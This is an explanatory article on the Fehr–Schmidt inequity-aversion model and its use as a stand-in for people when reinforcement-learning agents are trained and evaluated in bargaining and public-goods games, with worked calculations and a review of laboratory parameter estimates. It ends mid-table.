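# Simple models of human fairness as substitutes for people in training cooperative AI agents

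## What a fairness model is and how it can take a person's place

A fairness model is a formula that describes how much a person cares about other people's earnings as well as their own. Behavioural economists use such models to explain why participants in experiments turn down free money or share it with strangers. The best-known model is based on inequity aversion, a preference for equal payoffs strong enough that a person will give up some money to reduce the gap between their payoff and someone else's. An AI agent (a program that chooses its own actions) needs practice before it can bargain or cooperate with people, so computer scientists have since adopted fairness models, which can take a person's place in the agent's training or testing.

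The main reason for using a stand-in is the time that training with people would take. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning (RL), which means trial and error guided by a numerical reward. In *Cognitive Models as Simulators*, Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish (2022) gave their agents 10,000 practice rounds of a simple bargaining game, and 100,000 rounds of a variant. A person who took ten seconds to answer each offer would need about 28 hours for the shorter run and more than eleven days, without sleep, for the longer one. By comparison, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, the economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999) tallied 875 offers that people had made in the same game, in experiments from Indonesia to the United States.

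### Three games and what people do in them

Economists measure fairness with small games played for real money. The players are usually anonymous strangers who meet only once, so neither reputation nor the hope of a later favour can explain a generous choice.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept any positive amount, and the proposer, knowing this, would offer the smallest amount possible. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers actually offer 40 percent on average and responders reject 16 percent of offers. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of ultimatum and dictator experiments, reports that most responders refuse offers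 of 20 percent or less. Larger sums weaken this pattern but don't remove it. In an Indonesian experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, the stake equalled three months' income, and 57 percent of proposers still offered between 40 and 50 percent.

In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other cannot reject the split. A purely self-interested player would give nothing, but *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), a review of three decades of research, puts the typical gift at around 20 percent, and some pooled estimates are as high as 28 percent. Individuals vary widely. In one experiment, about a fifth of dictators gave nothing, a fifth gave half, and the rest gave something in between. Gifts in the dictator game are generally smaller than offers in the ultimatum game, which suggests that fear of rejection explains part of the apparent generosity of ultimatum proposers.

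In the public goods game, each member of a group receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, including those who put nothing in. Suppose four players hold $10 each and the experimenter doubles the pot. Each dollar a player contributes returns only 50 cents to that player, so each player earns the most by contributing nothing. Yet if all four contribute everything, they finish with $20 each, instead of the $10 they would have if nobody contributed. A situation like this, in which each player gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma.

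Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, analysed 237 public goods games with 17,940 participants. On average, people began by contributing 49 percent of their money, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. In the final round of the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, 73 percent of participants contributed nothing. People contribute more when they can pay to reduce one another's earnings. In one such experiment, roughly 80 percent of participants contributed everything in the final round, although most of the same people contributed close to nothing when they could not punish free riders this way.

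Pure self-interest cannot explain the rejections, the dictators' gifts or the costly punishment, since in each case people give up money with nothing to gain later. Contributions to the common pot are weaker evidence against self-interest. Burton-Chellew and West attribute them largely to confusion, because many players do not see at first that contributing costs them money and learn it gradually from their earnings. They cite versions of the game in which contributing everything is best for both the individual and the group. Any player who understood the rules, whether selfish or generous, would contribute everything, but contributions in these games started at about 66 percent.

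Plain altruism does not fit the results either. An altruist would give money away in the dictator game but would never reject an offer, because a rejection leaves both players poorer. A workable theory therefore has to explain why people sometimes pay to raise another person's earnings and sometimes to lower them.

### The Fehr–Schmidt formula

Fehr and Schmidt proposed that the difference lies in who is ahead. In their model, people dislike having less than others and also dislike, usually less strongly, having more. For two players, i and j, the formula is:

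Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Uᵢ is player i's utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the player prefers. xᵢ and xⱼ are the amounts of money that players i and j receive. The term max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) is i's shortfall relative to j, and max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0) is i's lead over j. Each term is zero when there is no such gap. The envy parameter, αᵢ, measures how much i minds each dollar of shortfall, and the guilt parameter, βᵢ, measures how much i minds each dollar of lead.

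A responder with α = 1 who is offered $2 out of $10 would get a utility of 2 − 1 × (8 − 2) = −4 from accepting, since the proposer would keep $8. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and gives a utility of 0, so the responder rejects. Accepting $4 would give a utility of 4 − 1 × (6 − 4) = 2, so the responder accepts. The guilt parameter doesn't affect these results because both offers give the responder less than the proposer.

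The model requires that β be at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α. These limits are easier to grasp as trades. A person with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it to the other player. At β = 1 the same person would be willing to throw a dollar away just to shrink the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt considered implausible. Envy has no upper limit. A person who is behind will give up one dollar if doing so costs the other player at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is $2 when α = 1 and only $1.25 when α = 4. (Readers who turn to Fehr and Charness will find α with the opposite sign, because they define it as the weight a person puts on the other player's payoff.)

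For a group of n players, the formula averages the comparisons with each of the others:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − (αᵢ / (n − 1)) · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − (βᵢ / (n − 1)) · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The symbol Σ means "add up over every other player j". Dividing by n − 1 keeps the weight of fairness the same in large and small groups. In the public goods example above, suppose three players contribute their $10 and the fourth contributes nothing. The contributors get $15 each and the free rider gets $25. If the free rider has β = 0.25, the utility of free riding is 25 − (0.25 / 3) × 30 = 22.5, which is still more than the 20 from contributing like everyone else. With β = 0.6, it drops to 19, so the player prefers to contribute. A contributor with α = 1 has a utility of 15 − (1 / 3) × 10, or about 11.7, and may well stop contributing next time.

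People differ, so a model that stands in for them needs a range of parameter values. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 percent of people have α = 0, 30 percent have 0.5, 30 percent have 1 and 10 percent have 4. For guilt, they assumed that 30 percent have a value of 0, 30 percent have 0.25 and 40 percent have 0.6. They chose these numbers to be consistent with behaviour in the ultimatum game and did not estimate them person by person.

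Because the formula is made of straight lines, it predicts that a dictator with β below 0.5 gives nothing and one with β above 0.5 gives exactly half, but many real dictators give an amount in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged this and suggested a curved version to fix it. The formula also includes only final payoffs, while rival theories explain the same behaviour by other motives, such as repaying kind or hostile intentions, or wanting to raise the group's total earnings and help whoever has least.

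### How an agent learns from a stand-in

An RL agent typically starts with little or no information about which actions bring rewards. It tries different actions and gradually shifts towards those that have brought the highest rewards. Nobandegani and colleagues trained agents to play the proposer in the ultimatum game, with a choice of eleven offers, from nothing to the whole sum in steps of 10 percent. For each offer, the program kept a count of acceptances and rejections. Before every round, it used those counts to draw a random estimate of each offer's chance of acceptance, then multiplied the estimate by the value of the money the agent stood to gain. It made the offer with the highest result. The estimates vary widely for an offer that has had few trials, so the program keeps testing it from time to time. As the counts grow, the estimates vary less and the offers become more consistent.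 The simulated responder in this study followed a different psychological model, but the same procedure would work with the Fehr–Schmidt formula.

With enough practice, an agent of this kind approaches a best response, meaning the behaviour that earns the most against a given partner. For a Fehr–Schmidt responder, the best response can be calculated without training. If the proposer offers a share s below one half, the responder's utility from accepting is s − α(1 − 2s). This equals zero when s = α / (1 + 2α), and the responder rejects anything smaller. At α = 1 the threshold is one third, so an agent whose reward is its own money will learn to offer slightly more than a third, or $3.34 out of $10. This offer is moderately fair even though the agent's reward does not include fairness. If the responder could not reject offers, the agent's best response would be to offer nothing.

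### Partner, reward or yardstick

A fairness model can play three roles in an agent's development. It can be the simulated partner that the agent trains against, the agent's own reward, or the measure designers use to score finished agents and choose among them. These roles are easy to confuse, but each depends on a different assumption about people. One project may combine several roles. An early example, *Artificial agents learning human fairness* (de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, 2008), uses the same formula as a rule for rejecting deals and as the reward for the learning agents.

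A simulated partner has to predict human choices correctly, but it need not be right about motives. An agent that meets the right pattern of acceptances and rejections will learn the right lesson whatever the reasons behind them. A good average fit is not enough, however, because an agent looking for a best response lowers its offers until the partner is about to refuse, and even small errors around that point can greatly reduce what it earns. Under Fehr and Schmidt's own assumptions, one person in ten has α = 4 and refuses anything below $4.44. The agent that learned to offer $3.34 would earn nothing from any of these people.

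The predictions also have to hold when the game changes, so people's motives still matter. Burton-Chellew and West found that contributions to the common pot decline faster in smaller groups and in games where each contributed dollar returns less to the contributor. One would expect this if people were learning from their own earnings, which are easier to interpret in those conditions. If that explanation is correct, a fairness formula fitted to one version of the game could mislead an agent about another. Fehr and Schmidt built their model to explain the stable behaviour that emerges after several rounds, and they noted that it cannot explain how play changes before then. The model could therefore also mislead an agent in everyday use, which may often deal with people who are in their first round.

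Using the formula as the agent's reward removes the need for a partner who can object. Giving away a dollar costs the agent one dollar and narrows its lead by two, so an agent with β above 0.5 will share equally even with someone who has no veto. In this role, the formula's predictive accuracy matters much less than whether people would endorse the goal it gives the agent. The guilt term seems a reasonable candidate, but the envy term is harder to defend. With α = 1, an agent that had fallen behind would spend a dollar of its own whenever this cost the other person more than two. Envy is necessary in a simulated partner, because a responder without it would accept any positive offer and the agent would learn to offer almost nothing. But probably few people would want the same trait in a machine that negotiates with them. Designers must also decide what counts as the "payoff" of a program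 that has no use for money.

A fairness model used to evaluate agents has to track what people value. De Jong and colleagues argued that a definition of fairness based on experiments with people should be used alongside established measures of a society's well-being, such as the average payoff or the payoff of the worst-off member. But the model may not pick the right agent. Suppose agent A leaves a person and their counterpart with $5 each, while agent B gets the person $8 and the counterpart $12. For a person with α = 1, the Fehr–Schmidt score is 5 for agent A and 8 − 4 = 4 for agent B, so designers would keep agent A even though it leaves the person $3 poorer. With α = 0.5, agent B scores 6, so they would choose it instead. A cruder measure based only on the gap between the two payoffs would rate a deal that left both parties with nothing as highly as agent A's.

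An equal split may also not always be the right target. Fehr and Schmidt treated it as the fair outcome because participants in a laboratory arrive as strangers and receive their roles by chance. In other settings, one party may have done more of the work, and Fehr and Charness caution that equity and equality do not always coincide. In such cases, a measure based on equal payoffs would give an agent a lower score for reaching an unequal division that both parties consider fair.

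## Theory: what an agent learns from an inequity-averse partner or reward

In small games, one can work out on paper, before training, what an agent will learn from the Fehr–Schmidt formula. The answer depends on whether the formula describes the agent's partner, which is the simpler case, or supplies the agent's own reward.

### The acceptance threshold

As shown above, a responder in the ultimatum game rejects any share below the acceptance threshold, α / (1 + 2α). An offer of more than one half puts the responder ahead, so the guilt term applies instead of the envy term. Accepting a share s then gives a utility of s − β(2s − 1). This is positive for any β below 1, so the responder never rejects an offer for being too generous.

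As Fehr and Schmidt point out, the threshold rises quickly with α at first and then flattens. It is 20 percent of the sum at α = 1/3, 30 percent at α = 0.75, and only 44 percent at α = 4, and it never reaches 50 percent. Errors in measuring α therefore matter most for people with little envy. The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the sum, so a simulated responder who refuses $3 out of $10 also refuses $3,000 out of $10,000. Real people become somewhat more willing to accept low shares as the stakes grow, so an agent trained with this partner might offer them more than it needs to.

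An agent whose reward is its own money learns to offer exactly the threshold, since every extra cent comes out of its earnings. Fehr and Schmidt prove that any proposer who knows the responder's α and has a β below 0.5 makes this offer in equilibrium.

A learning agent can find its partner's rejection threshold by trial and error. In one simulation, de Jong and colleagues used a responder with α = 0.6, who rejects anything below 27.3 out of 100. Over 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each, the agent kept 72.3 on average, against a theoretical maximum of 72.7. When the researchers removed the responder's right to reject, an agent with the same settings kept all 100. The agent's reward also included a guilt parameter of 0.3, which is too low to affect either result. The agent had learned how little its partner would accept, and it had no reason to share once the partner could no longer reject an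 offer.

Its offers alone might not reveal this. Suppose an agent, like the one that Nobandegani and colleagues trained, can make offers only in steps of 10 percent. A responder with α = 1 rejects offers below one third, so the agent's best offer is 40 percent. People also offer 40 percent on average, so the agent would look as generous as a typical person even though its reward doesn't include fairness.

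### Learning near a cliff edge

In *Efficient agents for Cliff-Edge environments with a large set of decision options*, Katz and Kraus compare the proposer to someone walking towards the edge of a cliff, whose view improves with each step until they step over the edge. A shop setting a price and a bidder in a sealed auction face the same problem. With α = 1, a proposer loses one point of the sum by offering one percentage point too much, and about 67 by offering one point too little.

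This causes problems for learning methods that rely on small changes in behaviour producing small changes in reward. The agent that de Jong and colleagues built compares two nearby demands in each round and moves towards the better one, with a step size that depends on the difference in reward. Near the edge, one demand could bring almost the maximum reward and the other none, and the resulting jump sometimes took the agent far outside the range of possible demands. If both demands were too high, neither brought any reward, so the agent had no information about which way to move. The researchers therefore limited the size of the jumps and treated the lower of two failed demands as the better one. In a related game where two agents claim shares at the same time, agents with these changes maintained a valid agreement in every run, while agents without them never did.

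Katz and Kraus designed a learning rule that searches for the lowest offer people will accept. When a person accepts an offer, the agent raises its estimates for all higher offers and for slightly lower ones. After a rejection, it lowers its estimates for all lower offers and for slightly higher ones. If its opening offer of 70 out of 100 is accepted, the agent tries 55 next and keeps lowering its offer until someone refuses. The adjustments become finer with experience. Because the agent meets each person only once, it cannot learn any individual's threshold and has to learn how thresholds vary across the population.

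### The cost of training on an average person

Simplifying the population to one typical person can substantially reduce a proposer's earnings. The distribution that Fehr and Schmidt assumed illustrates this, whether or not it describes real people accurately. Its four types, with α = 0, 0.5, 1 and 4, make up 30, 30, 30 and 10 percent of people and have acceptance thresholds of 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 4/9. The table shows what a proposer would earn from various offers, assuming that people accept an offer exactly at their threshold.

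| Share offered | People who accept | Proposer's average earnings (share of the sum) |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 0.45 |
| 0.315 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 1/3 | 90% | 0.60 |
| 4/9 | 100% | 0.56 |
| 1/2 | 100% | 0.50 |

The best offer is one third, which earns 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.60. The remaining tenth of the population would accept an offer of 4/9, but the proposer would then give up another ninth of the sum in every deal it already had. An agent trained on the whole population therefore learns to make offers that the most envious people reject. Offering enough for them to accept would earn more only if they made up more than a sixth of the population.

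Now suppose the designer trains the agent on a single responder with the population's mean α, which is 0.85. This responder's threshold is 0.85 / 2.7, or about 0.315. The agent learns to offer that amount, and in training it earns 0.685 every time. But the offer is slightly less than people with α = 1 require, so 40 percent of the population would reject it. The agent would earn 0.41 on average, nearly a third less than it could have earned. It would earn more by offering 0.25, which everyone who accepts 0.315 would also accept. If the designer averaged the thresholds instead of the α values, the agent would offer about 0.22, 70 percent of people would reject it, and it would earn only 0.23 on average.

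The agent trained on the average person offers too little, by less than two percentage points. If it had offered too much by the same amount, it would have lost about 0.017 of the sum instead of 0.19. A slightly high offer gives away only a little in each deal, whereas a slightly low one loses whole deals, so an agent that is unsure of a threshold should lean towards offering more. If it knows only that the threshold lies within some range below one half, with every value equally likely, its best offer is the top of that range.

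The losses are so abrupt partly because this population contains only four types of people. If thresholds were instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the best offer would be an equal split, earning 0.50, and missing it by a percentage point or two would barely reduce earnings. But an agent trained on a person with the average threshold, 0.25, would still lose half its deals and earn only 0.375. Designers can easily avoid this loss by drawing a new simulated responder from the population in each round.

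### When responders compete

An agent can learn something quite different from the same people if the rules change. Suppose the proposer makes one offer to five responders at once, and a random draw decides which of those who accept gets it. A responder can no longer prevent an unequal outcome by refusing if someone else accepts. Fehr and Schmidt show that when at least one responder has α = 0, the proposer offers nothing in the only equilibrium, unless the proposer feels unusually strong guilt. Under their assumed distribution, 83 percent of groups of five include such a responder.

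So an agent that offers a third of the sum when it faces one person at a time would usually learn to offer almost nothing when the same people compete. There is some evidence that people behave this way too. In the one experiment of this kind that Fehr and Schmidt cite, 71 percent of responders were willing to accept nothing by the fifth and final round. Proposers could not see what responders would accept, and still offered 15 percent on average.

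### The formula as the agent's reward

When the formula is the agent's own reward, it helps to rewrite it to show how much each player's money counts. With x as the agent's payoff and y as the other player's, the two-player version becomes:

- when the agent is ahead: U = (1 − β)x + βy
- when the agent is behind: U = (1 + α)x − αy

An agent that is ahead gives its own money a weight of 1 − β and the other player's money a weight of β, so a dictator switches from keeping everything to splitting equally once β passes 0.5. De Jong and colleagues confirmed this with a learning agent whose β was 0.7. It gave 49.9 out of 100 to a partner who could not reject the offer.

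This makes β a poor tool for fine adjustments. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.49 doesn't change the agent's gift, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 increases the gift from nothing to half the sum. A curved penalty, of the kind Fehr and Schmidt suggested for human dictators, would give a designer more control. For example, if the sum to be divided is 1 and the reward subtracts β times the square of the agent's lead, the agent gives a quarter at β = 0.5 and three eighths at β = 1.

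The switching point also depends on the number of people involved. With n players, β has to exceed (n − 1)/n before the agent will give anything away, because each dollar it gives narrows the gap with the recipient by $2 but the gap with each other player by only $1. An agent with β = 0.6 and $12 to divide splits the money equally with one other person. With two others, keeping everything gives a utility of 12 − (0.6 / 2) × 24 = 4.8, while an equal three-way split gives only 4, so the agent keeps it all. A designer who had tested the agent only in pairs would not expect it to stop sharing in a larger group.

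Smaller values of β can matter when the agent is unsure whether its partner will accept. In the mixed population described above, a proposer with no guilt offers 1/3, but Fehr and Schmidt calculate that one with β above about 0.235 offers 4/9. Guilt makes a large lead less valuable, so the agent is less willing to risk a rejection for it.

The limits that economists place on β are also worth keeping in software. If β is above 1, an agent that is ahead gains utility by losing money. With β = 1.2, an agent that has $10 while its partner has $4 gets a utility of 2.8. It could raise this to 4 by destroying $6 of its own money, which would help no one. A negative β rewards the agent for being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believed that some people are like this, but left these preferences out because they hardly affected the results of the games in the study. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and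 colleagues, 2023), a study of agents that negotiate in English, lists β = −1 among the possible rewards, for an agent that wants its partner to do badly.

### Preferring a deal that is worse for both sides

Chawla and colleagues set both α and β to 0.75 for their "fair" agents. Such an agent gets a utility of 5 from a deal that gives each side 5 points, but only 7 − 0.75 × 3 = 4.75 from a deal that gives it 7 points and its partner 10. It therefore prefers the first deal, although both sides would get more points from the second. This can happen in practice because negotiators often value the same items differently, and an agent with a selfish reward did reach a 7–10 deal with a person in the study's trial.

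The problem does not depend on these particular numbers. Suppose that, compared with an equal deal, an alternative gives the agent g more points and its partner h more. The agent turns the alternative down whenever:

h > g × (1 + α) / α

At α = 0.75, the agent refuses a deal that would benefit both sides if the partner would gain more than about 2.33 times as much as the agent. In the example, the partner gains 2.5 times as much. Lowering α to 0.1 raises the limit to 11 times, which makes such refusals rarer, but with any positive α the agent would still refuse some of these deals.

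The guilt term does not cause this problem. If α is 0 and β is between 0 and 1, the agent's utility is the smaller of x and (1 − β)x + βy. Both rise when both players' payoffs rise, so the agent always prefers a deal that is better for both. A designer who wants an agent to share without turning down such deals could therefore keep the guilt term and drop the envy term.

Envy can also lead an agent to harm others for no material gain. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple video game in which two agents collected apples in separate rooms. One room had twice as many apples as the other, and the agent in the poorer room could press a button to remove its neighbour's uncollected apples. Agents with an envy term learned to press the button, although this gained them no apples.

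### When a fairness reward leads to cooperation

In a public goods game, the agent's choice can also depend on what the rest of the group does. Let m be the amount a player gets back from each dollar they contribute. Contributing a dollar then costs the player 1 − m and reduces their guilt by at most β. Fehr and Schmidt show that a player with m + β < 1 will therefore contribute nothing, whatever the others do. In the earlier example, in which four players have $10 each and the experimenter doubles the pot, m is 0.5, so only players with β above 0.5 might contribute.

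Even these players contribute only when the others do too. Suppose three of the four have α = 1 and β = 0.6 and contribute everything, while the fourth is selfish and contributes nothing. Each contributor's utility is then about 11.7, as calculated earlier. If one of them withdrew, that player would have $20, the same as the free rider, and the two remaining contributors would have $10 each. The withdrawing player's utility would be 20 − (0.6 / 3) × 20 = 16, so withdrawing is better than contributing, and cooperation collapses.

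More generally, let k be the number of players with m + β < 1 in a group of n. If k / (n − 1) is greater than m / 2, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing. With four players and m = 0.5, one such player is enough, since 1/3 is greater than 1/4. Under the assumed distribution, only 40 percent of people have a β of at least 0.5, so the chance that all four members of a random group do is 0.4⁴, or 2.56 percent. Even in those groups, learning agents could get stuck at zero contributions, because no player gains by being the first to contribute.

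Larger groups with higher returns can tolerate some free riding. Players with m + β > 1 can keep contributing as long as, for each of them:

k / (n − 1) < (m + β − 1) / (α + β)

In a group of ten with m = 0.75, contributors with α = 1 and β = 0.6 would keep contributing with one selfish player in the group, but not with two. The right-hand side gets smaller as α rises, so envy makes cooperation harder to sustain.

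The effect of envy reverses if players can pay to reduce one another's earnings. A sufficiently envious contributor will pay to punish free riders, and the threat can persuade selfish players to contribute. In Fehr and Schmidt's four-player example, where m is 0.4 and taking a dollar from someone costs about 20 cents, one player with α of at least 1.5 and β of at least 0.6 is enough to sustain full cooperation. They estimate that 61 percent of random groups could do this, assuming that the most envious people also feel the most guilt. This complicates the case for dropping the envy term, because an agent with α = 0 will accept a deal that is better for everyone but has no reason to pay to punish a free rider. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilt-driven agents as "quite exploitable", because cooperation required a whole population of them.

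### Comparing payoffs over time

The original formula compares final payoffs, but agents in longer games receive rewards at different times. Hughes and colleagues adapted it by giving each player a running total. At each step, the program multiplies the old total by a number below 1 and adds any new reward, so older rewards count less. It then applies the envy and guilt penalties to the differences between these totals.

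Parameter values from one-off games don't carry over to this version, because the agent is penalized repeatedly for the same lead. Suppose the running total keeps 95 percent of its value at each step. If an agent collects one apple while the others collect none, its lead starts at 1 and shrinks to 0.95, 0.90 and so on, adding up to 20 over time. With β = 0.05, the value that worked best for Hughes and colleagues, the total penalty approaches 1, which equals the reward for the apple. A guilt parameter too small to change how much a dictator gives can therefore strongly influence behavior in a long game.

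Inequity-averse rewards are still in use. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) includes one as a baseline for a newer method, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) uses one to study games in which players have unequal opportunities. Such games are a known difficulty for the formula. Fehr and Schmidt predicted that cooperation would be harder to sustain if the common pot were worth more to some players than to others, because the outcome with the highest total payoff would no longer give everyone the same amount. If the difference were large enough, they expected cooperation to fail even if players could punish each other.

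A related objection is that the formula depends only on what players receive, not on what they have done. *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a cooperator and a free rider who earn the same amount look identical to an agent with this reward. It proposes scaling each player's reward by that player's effect on the shared environment before making the comparison. The program measures this effect by comparing the current state of the game with an estimate of what it would have been without that player. The agent can then take contributions into account, but only as accurately as that estimate allows.

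## Laboratory tests of how well the model predicts people

A simulated partner is useful only if its α and β resemble those of the people it replaces. Fehr and Schmidt assumed a distribution for the two parameters in 1999, and researchers have since measured them in dozens of experiments.

How well the formula performs depends on the test. The easiest test is to fit it to choices that people have already made. Self-interest is the special case in which α and β are both zero, so a researcher who picks the parameters after seeing the data can never get a worse fit than self-interest would give. Out-of-sample prediction is a harder test, in which the researcher fits the parameters to some choices and then predicts others. The researcher may predict the behavior of a group, such as the share of people who will cooperate, or one person's choice in a new game. The formula can predict a group correctly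 and still be wrong about the individuals in it. If it predicts that Ann will share and Bob won't, but Bob shares and Ann doesn't, it is right about the number of sharers and wrong about both people.

### How researchers measure envy and guilt

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann's *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (2011) measured α with an ultimatum game over £20. As responders, participants marked whether they would accept each whole-pound offer. Someone who accepts £6 but refuses £5 should be indifferent at some offer in between, and the researchers took the midpoint, £5.50. Accepting that offer is then worth the same as rejecting it, which is zero, so 5.5 − α(14.5 − 5.5) = 0 and α is about 0.61.

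An ordinary dictator game shows only whether β is above or below 0.5. To measure it more precisely, the researchers gave each participant 21 choices. In each, the participant could either keep £20 and leave the other person with nothing, or have both receive the same amount, which rose from £0 to £20 across the list. Someone who first prefers equality at £11 each is indifferent at about £10.50. Keeping the £20 has a utility of 20 − 20β, and setting this equal to 10.50 gives β = 0.475. The researchers excluded 11 of the 72 participants because they had no single switching point in one of the two lists.

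Another method is to collect many choices from each person and estimate the parameters statistically. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, had students in Zurich choose 117 times between two divisions of money, and repeated the exercise three months later. They then searched for the parameters that made the recorded choices most likely, allowing for mistakes with this rule:

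P(X) = exp(σU(X)) / [exp(σU(X)) + exp(σU(Y))]

P(X) is the probability that a person chooses division X over division Y, U is the utility of each division, and σ measures how sensitive the person is to the difference. At σ = 0 the person chooses at random, and at very high values the person almost always picks the division with the higher utility. The rule is also useful in simulations because a responder who follows it sometimes accepts an offer just below the threshold and sometimes refuses one just above it. For a learning agent, the probability of acceptance then rises steeply but smoothly as offers improve, instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at the threshold.

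### The dispute over the 1999 parameters

Fehr and Schmidt argued that the distribution they had chosen to match the ultimatum game could also explain behaviour in other games. In *Experimental economics*, Binmore and Shaked (2010) used the literature on inequity aversion as a case study in why their field needed stricter standards. They restated their central objection in a rejoinder, saying that the data did not support Fehr and Schmidt's claims for the theory.

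In their reply, Fehr and Schmidt listed three charges and wrote that the critics had withdrawn two of them. One of those two had resulted from an error in Shaked's analysis, perhaps prompted by a misprint in a proposition, and the other concerned markets in which several proposers or responders compete. The remaining charge was that the 1999 paper had not calibrated the model with ultimatum data and had not used that calibration to explain four other games. This charge matters most for anyone building a substitute for people. The model's success in the other games would count as out-of-sample prediction if its parameter values came from the ultimatum game alone, but it would be closer to a good fit if Fehr and Schmidt had some freedom to adjust the values to those games.

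Eckel and Gintis (2010), in *Blaming the messenger*, defended the model with many experiments in which people appear to dislike inequality. Binmore and Shaked answered that neither reply had challenged any of the facts in their critique. The two sides were partly addressing different questions, since people could dislike inequality even if the 1999 numbers poorly estimated how much.

Measurements by Blanco and colleagues help settle part of the dispute. They sorted their 61 remaining participants into the four bands of α that Fehr and Schmidt had used in 1999, and found 31, 33, 23 and 13 percent in the bands, compared with the 30, 30, 30 and 10 percent that Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. The match for β was worse. Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that 40 percent of people have a β of at least 0.5, but Blanco and colleagues found 56 percent.

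Fehr and Schmidt assumed that the most envious people also feel the most guilt, but they had no data on the same people in different games. Blanco and colleagues found almost no correlation between envy (α) and guilt (β) (−0.03), and 23 of the 61 participants had more guilt than envy, which the model rules out. This weakens some of the model's predictions about cooperation. In the model, a single player with α of at least 1.5 and β of at least 0.6 can sustain full cooperation in a group of four by threatening to punish free riders. Under the 1999 assumptions, 10 percent of people are like this, so about 34 percent of groups would include at least one. If envy and guilt were unrelated, only 4 percent of people would be, and the share of groups would fall to 15 percent.

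The two distributions of α look alike when sorted into bands, but they differ in a way that would matter to a learning agent. A selfish proposer's best offer to the 1999 population was a third of the sum. With the responders in this experiment, offers of £6 to £9 would have earned the proposer only £9.00 to £9.60 on average, so the best offer was half. One likely reason is that Fehr and Schmidt placed 30 percent of people at exactly α = 1, and all of them accept a third. In the experiment, people in the corresponding band had values of α from 0.92 to 4.5 and acceptance thresholds from 32 to 45 percent. An agent trained on the 1999 population would have offered these people too little.

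### Average values and their spread

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) collects 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles. The table compares the averages of these estimates with those Fehr and Schmidt assumed. In "strategic games", such as the ultimatum game, a person's earnings also depend on what someone else does. In "individual choices", such as the dictator game, one person decides alone.

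| | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Average assumed in 1999 | 0.85 | 0.315 |
| Average across studies | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 95% interval for that average | 0.30 to 0.64 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Average from strategic games | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Average from individual choices | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Lowest and highest estimate | −0.46 to 4.50 | −2.12 to 0.97 |

The average β is close to the value assumed in 1999, but the average α is little more than half its assumed value. An earlier version of the analysis, with 85 estimates, put α at a similar 0.43. Both averages are positive, so people in these experiments seem to dislike inequality whether they are behind or ahead. However, 57 of the 145 estimates of α are zero or negative. A negative α means that people who are behind still place some value on the other person's earnings, which is closer to altruism than to envy.

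Almost none of the variation between estimates comes from sampling error. For α, about 42 percent of the variation is between estimates from the same study and 58 percent is between studies. The kind of task explains an important part of the variation. Measured envy is more than three times as high in strategic games as in individual choices, while measured guilt is lower. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that α in strategic games reflects a wish to pay back unkind treatment as well as a dislike of having less than others.

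A simulated responder with α = 0.83 rejects any offer below 31 percent of the sum. With α = 0.24, the threshold is 16 percent, so an agent trained with that responder would learn to make offers that most real responders refuse. Both are legitimate estimates of α, but only 0.83 suits a simulated bargaining partner, because it comes from strategic games.

Estimates of β also seem to depend on where the experiment took place. They were about 0.2 higher in France, Italy, Spain and Turkey than in northern Europe or the United States, although some regions contributed few studies. Estimates did not differ reliably between students and other participants, or between online and laboratory experiments.

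The assumption that envy is stronger than guilt has weak support. The difference between the two averages is not statistically significant, and β was at least as large as α in 83 of the 140 cases with estimates of both. When Nunnari and Pozzi adjusted for possible bias in which results journals publish, α fell to 0.34 and β rose to 0.40. They did not find the evidence of such a bias compelling, because the pattern that suggests it could also come from the limits of the tasks used to measure the parameters.

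No single pair of averages describes a typical person. If every dictator had a β of 0.33, none would give anything, so the formula can reproduce real gifts only if β varies between people and is above 0.5 for some of them.

### Right about the group, wrong about the person

Blanco and colleagues tested whether the α and β they had measured predicted what the same people did in other roles. Participants also made an offer in the ultimatum game and played two other games. They did not learn the results of any game until the end.

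In the public goods game, two players had £10 each, and every pound contributed returned 70p to both of them. The other game was a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's choice before responding. Mutual cooperation paid £14 each and mutual defection £10 each. If only one player defected, the defector got £17 and the cooperator £7. A second mover who defects after the first mover cooperates gains £3 but ends up £10 ahead, so the formula predicts defection when β is below 0.3. A first mover who cooperates risks ending up £10 behind. Given how many participants had a β above 0.3, the formula predicts that first movers will cooperate only if α is below 0.52.

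The next table compares these predictions with what people did. The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, show how often the formula predicted individuals' choices correctly and how often the same guess for everyone would have been correct.

| Choice | Who should make it | Number predicted | Number observed | Individuals predicted correctly | Correct with one guess for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
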